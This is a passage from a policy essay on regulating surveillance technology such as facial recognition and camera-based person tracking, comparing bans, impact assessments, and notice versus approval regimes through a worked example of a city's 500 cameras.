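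These examples show that publicity can work, but Froomkin chose them to support the proposal. Immigration and Customs Enforcement kept using Mobile Fortify after the press exposed it. A clothing shop needs its customers' goodwill much more than an immigration agency needs the goodwill of the people it scans.

Critics of environmental statements say they are expensive, slow and full of standard text, and critics of notices in general say nobody reads them. Froomkin replies that journalists and campaign groups would read them on the public's behalf. That is plausible for a national police system, but less so for a system in a town with no local newspaper. Lawsuits also have limits, since an American agency can still go ahead if it fully describes the damage it will do.

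### Should some systems be banned instead?

EDRi approved of the final RFID method in 2011, but it opposes letting an assessment decide whether police may scan crowds for faces. *How to fight Biometric Mass Surveillance after the AI Act* (EDRi, 2024) argues that such surveillance treats everyone as a suspect and can never be necessary and proportionate. On this view, assessments and approvals do harm by making an unacceptable practice look lawful. EDRi warned that the AI Act's exceptions could legalise live facial recognition, which no EU country had explicitly allowed before, and Italy's 2026 law is consistent with that warning.

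Assessing systems one at a time can also hide a gradual increase in surveillance. *Privacy Nicks* (2024) describes how small intrusions, each too minor to challenge people's expectations of privacy, can make surveillance normal. The city's cameras began as a way to watch traffic. If the city assesses only the new software, it will take the 500 cameras for granted and consider only the effect of a small addition. It should have to assess the cameras and the software together.

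Supporters of facial recognition can argue that a ban would prevent arrests like those for kidnap and rape during the Croydon pilot. A ban also covers only the systems it defines, and the AI Act's ban would not stop the city from following a woman by her red coat. EU countries can extend the ban on live police use, as EDRi urges, but they would need different wording to cover tracking by clothing.

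Lawmakers can ban some uses and require assessments for others. Selbst thinks assessments are generally worthwhile, but accepts that facial recognition may need stronger rules immediately and that reformers may get only one chance to pass a law. An assessment can also lead to a decision not to use a system. The framework in the AI Now Institute's *Algorithmic Impact Assessments* is meant to help communities decide whether a public body should use a system at all. The case for a ban is strongest where police would scan everyone all the time to catch minor offenders, and weaker where they would scan for a few hours to find a kidnapped child.

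### What does delay cost?

Businesses often object that privacy law costs more than lawmakers expect. *Who regulates the regulators* (2020), a paper from the Institute of Economic Affairs, a British free-market think tank, argues that the GDPR cost businesses much more than the European Commission had predicted and appears to have harmed competition and investment. The paper criticises the GDPR as a whole, so it does not show what a DPIA costs. In the studies reviewed by Iwaya and colleagues, some practitioners called assessment methods "too onerous", and small companies were particularly disadvantaged. Other practitioners thought the benefits far outweighed the costs, because changing a design early is cheaper than rebuilding a finished system.

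A legal opinion by AWO (2023) records the objection that compulsory fundamental rights assessments would repeat duties already in the AI Act and the GDPR. The 2026 amendment largely met this objection by letting operators reuse parts of their DPIAs.

Police can make the stronger argument that a wanted man may attack someone else while an authority reads a report. An emergency procedure can deal with much of this, as the AI Act's 24-hour rule does for live searches. Delay also matters only to the extent that the system works. If police had waited three months to start a camera trial like the one at London's stations, which had produced no correct alerts by June 2026, they would have missed few arrests. While they waited, officers in the city could still search the recordings by hand, which is slower but doesn't track everyone else in the picture.

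### Who should write the method and carry out the assessment?

The safest arrangement is for the regulator to decide the final text of the assessment method after industry and civil society have commented on it. Industry understands the equipment, and a regulator working alone might miss technical problems. But the industry-led drafts for RFID and smart meters both failed to address harm adequately until regulators refused to endorse them. Independent experts can also write a method, as the European Law Institute did for public bodies in its *Model Rules on Impact Assessment of Algorithmic Decision-Making Systems*. The RFID method took almost two years, so the law should set a deadline and apply a basic version until the full one is ready.

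The form should include open questions, which Selbst lists among the important features of an assessment. A city can tick "yes" when asked only whether it considered alternatives, but it has to write an answer that an engineer or a judge can check when asked which alternatives it tried and why they failed. Open answers take longer to read and are harder to compare, so the form should also require a few fixed figures, such as error rates.

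No choice of assessor is fully independent. Staff know the system but work for the people who want it, and consultants depend on clients for their next contract. The authority could choose the assessor and charge the city, so the city couldn't hire someone agreeable. This would be slower and more expensive because an outsider has to learn how the system works, so it makes sense only for the riskiest systems. For the rest, a senior official should sign the report. A Dutch study in the review by Iwaya and colleagues found that sign-off by the main people responsible improved the quality of reports.

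### Should the authority approve the system or just receive the report?

If operators only have to submit their reports, as under the RFID arrangement, the burden is small and the authority at least learns that a system exists. Under an approval rule, the operator has to persuade the authority before it can start. The authority then shares the blame for a bad system, so it has reason to read the report carefully but also to be too cautious.

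Seattle's council shows that the power to approve does not guarantee refusals. An approval rule would have stopped Aena's trials only if it had barred the company from continuing until it fixed the faults.

The law must also specify what happens if the authority misses its deadline. If the authority is understaffed, automatic approval would let through systems whose assessments nobody has read, while automatic refusal would block harmless ones. A reasonable compromise is to let lower-risk systems start when the deadline passes, but make systems that identify or follow people in public wait for a decision. The authority could also approve a limited trial for an operator that does not yet know whether its system works, as was the case in New Zealand.

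### What should the public see, and whom should the city ask?

Full publication lets outsiders check the reasoning, but it can help attackers and may make staff less frank about faults. A summary avoids most of these problems, but an operator can leave out anything embarrassing. The best solution is probably to produce both a full report and a public summary, as Spiekermann-Hoff and Oetzel suggested for RFID, as long as the authority checks that the two agree. The city's summary should include the areas covered, the permitted uses, the test results, the rejected alternatives and the remaining risks.

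The summaries also need to be easy to find. Practitioners in the review by Iwaya and colleagues complained that some public bodies hid their assessments on their websites and that there was no central register. A register costs little to run, and one for RFID would have recorded how many operators carried out an assessment, which nobody can now establish.

Binns recounts that the Commission's first draft of the GDPR required operators to consult the people affected, the European Parliament removed this requirement as a "disproportionate burden", and the Council restored it in a weaker form. Parliament had a point, because a shop cannot ask every customer, but it can ask a sample, as the researchers did with 129 German shoppers.

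Open invitations are cheaper but less reliable. In one project in the review, the organisers repeatedly invited civil society groups, but few came and those who did had little to say. In Seattle, many people commented on the police cameras, but nobody could tell whether their views were typical of the city's residents. Our European city could question a random sample of residents and hold separate meetings with groups likely to face more searches. It should have to answer their main objections in writing, since otherwise it could consult them and ignore what they said.

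### Which tests, and when to repeat them?

An operator could rely on its supplier's figures, use an independent laboratory or test the system on its own site. Supplier figures cost nothing extra, but the Essex tests showed that a system can perform much worse in the street than in easier conditions. The riskiest systems therefore need a local test.

The city's software needs a further test because its errors accumulate from camera to camera. Suppose, for illustration, that it links a person correctly from one camera to the next 95% of the time. If the errors are independent, it will follow the right person across ten links only about 60% of the time (0.95^10). At 99% per link the figure is about 90%, and at 90% it is about 35%. A supplier could therefore advertise "95% accuracy" for a product that loses or confuses about two in five people over a long route. The city should have volunteers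 walk whole routes, in winter coats and in the dark, and should check whether the software confuses some groups more than others.

Testing cannot reveal every harm. A witness before a Canadian parliamentary committee warned, in testimony on openparliament.ca, that a large share of the harm done by algorithms may be impossible to foresee. That is a reason to repeat the assessment once the system is running, when the operator has complaints and errors to study.

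A fixed date is the simplest trigger for a new assessment, but it can waste effort on a system that has not changed. Requiring one when the system changes is more precise, but the operator usually decides whether a change matters. According to Binns, the European Parliament wanted operators to check regularly that they were keeping the promises in their assessments. The final GDPR requires a review only where necessary, and at least when the risk changes.

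The approval would be safer if it had limits. The city's approval could cover one version of the software, a stated number of cameras and two purposes, and expire after two years. Routine security updates would not need a new approval, but a change to the matching algorithm would require new tests. If police later wanted to search for people who had attended a demonstration, they would have to apply again, because that would be a new purpose.

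### Penalties and staff

Fines can make a company take an assessment seriously, but fining a city mostly moves public money from one budget to another. An order to switch off the system is more effective against a public body because it takes away the system the body wanted to use. An outside body must have the power to give that order, and the American rules for high-impact AI did not provide for this. Individuals should also be able to go to court, as Edward Bridges did, because an authority may be reluctant to challenge the police.

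The law should also penalise false or careless answers. If the only offence is failing to file a report, an operator can comply by filing a bad one. An honest mistake in a difficult forecast deserves more leniency than reporting a test result the operator knew was out of date.

None of these measures will work unless the regulator has enough staff. Regulators rarely have enough people for detailed audits, according to practitioners in the review by Iwaya and colleagues, and some governments have weakened them by withholding money. Suppose an authority receives 400 assessments a year and needs five working days to examine each one properly. That is 2,000 days of work, which would take ten full-time reviewers working 200 days a year. One reviewer could examine the riskiest tenth, with help from engineers who can judge a test.

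Operators could pay for the reviewers through fees, with larger systems charged more. The authority would then depend partly on the operators it regulates, so the fee should be the same whether it approves or refuses a system. Somebody must also identify the riskiest tenth of systems. If operators rate their own systems, they have the same incentive to choose "medium" as they do under the GDPR, so the law should list the systems that always need a full review.

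### The 500 cameras under two sets of rules

Existing EU law would probably require the city to carry out a DPIA but not a fundamental rights assessment, because the software recognises clothes rather than faces. Under a notice-only regime, the city would also have to send its assessment to the authority and publish a summary. Under an approval regime, it would need permission as well.

| | Notice only | Approval |
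|---|---|---|
| Reason for the system | The city states its purpose | The city must show why searching recordings by hand is not enough |
| Tests | The supplier's figures | Volunteers walk routes past the city's own cameras |
| Authority's role | Receives the report six weeks before launch and may comment | Must approve, refuse or set conditions within three months |
| First use | All 500 cameras | 40 cameras for six months |
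| New purpose or algorithm | The city decides whether to reassess | The city must apply again |
| Breach of the rules | A fine for not filing | An order to switch off the software |

If the city only had to give notice, the result would depend on who was paying attention. A reporter might find the summary and ask why the software can search for a person from a photograph, and the council might remove that function before the launch. If nobody noticed, the city would start tracking on all 500 cameras after six weeks. A resident could complain later, but by then the city would have paid for the software, trained its staff and perhaps solved a robbery with it.

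If the trial needed approval, the authority would receive the route tests before deciding. If the software followed the right person to the end of only 60% of routes, the authority could treat the two purposes differently, because a wrong route after a robbery can send officers to an innocent person's door, while staff searching for a lost child lose some time and can try another route. The authority could allow the trial for lost children and refuse it for robberies until the software improved, or allow both but forbid officers to stop anyone because of a route alone.

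The trial would delay the full system by at least nine months, including the authority's three, and in that time the city might fail to trace some robbers whom the full system would have found. But it would learn how often the software fails before relying on the results. It could also compare the streets covered by the 40 cameras with similar streets elsewhere in the city, as the New Zealand supermarkets did with their shops. If staff found lost children just as quickly by telephoning the camera operators, the city would not need to buy the software for the other 460 cameras.
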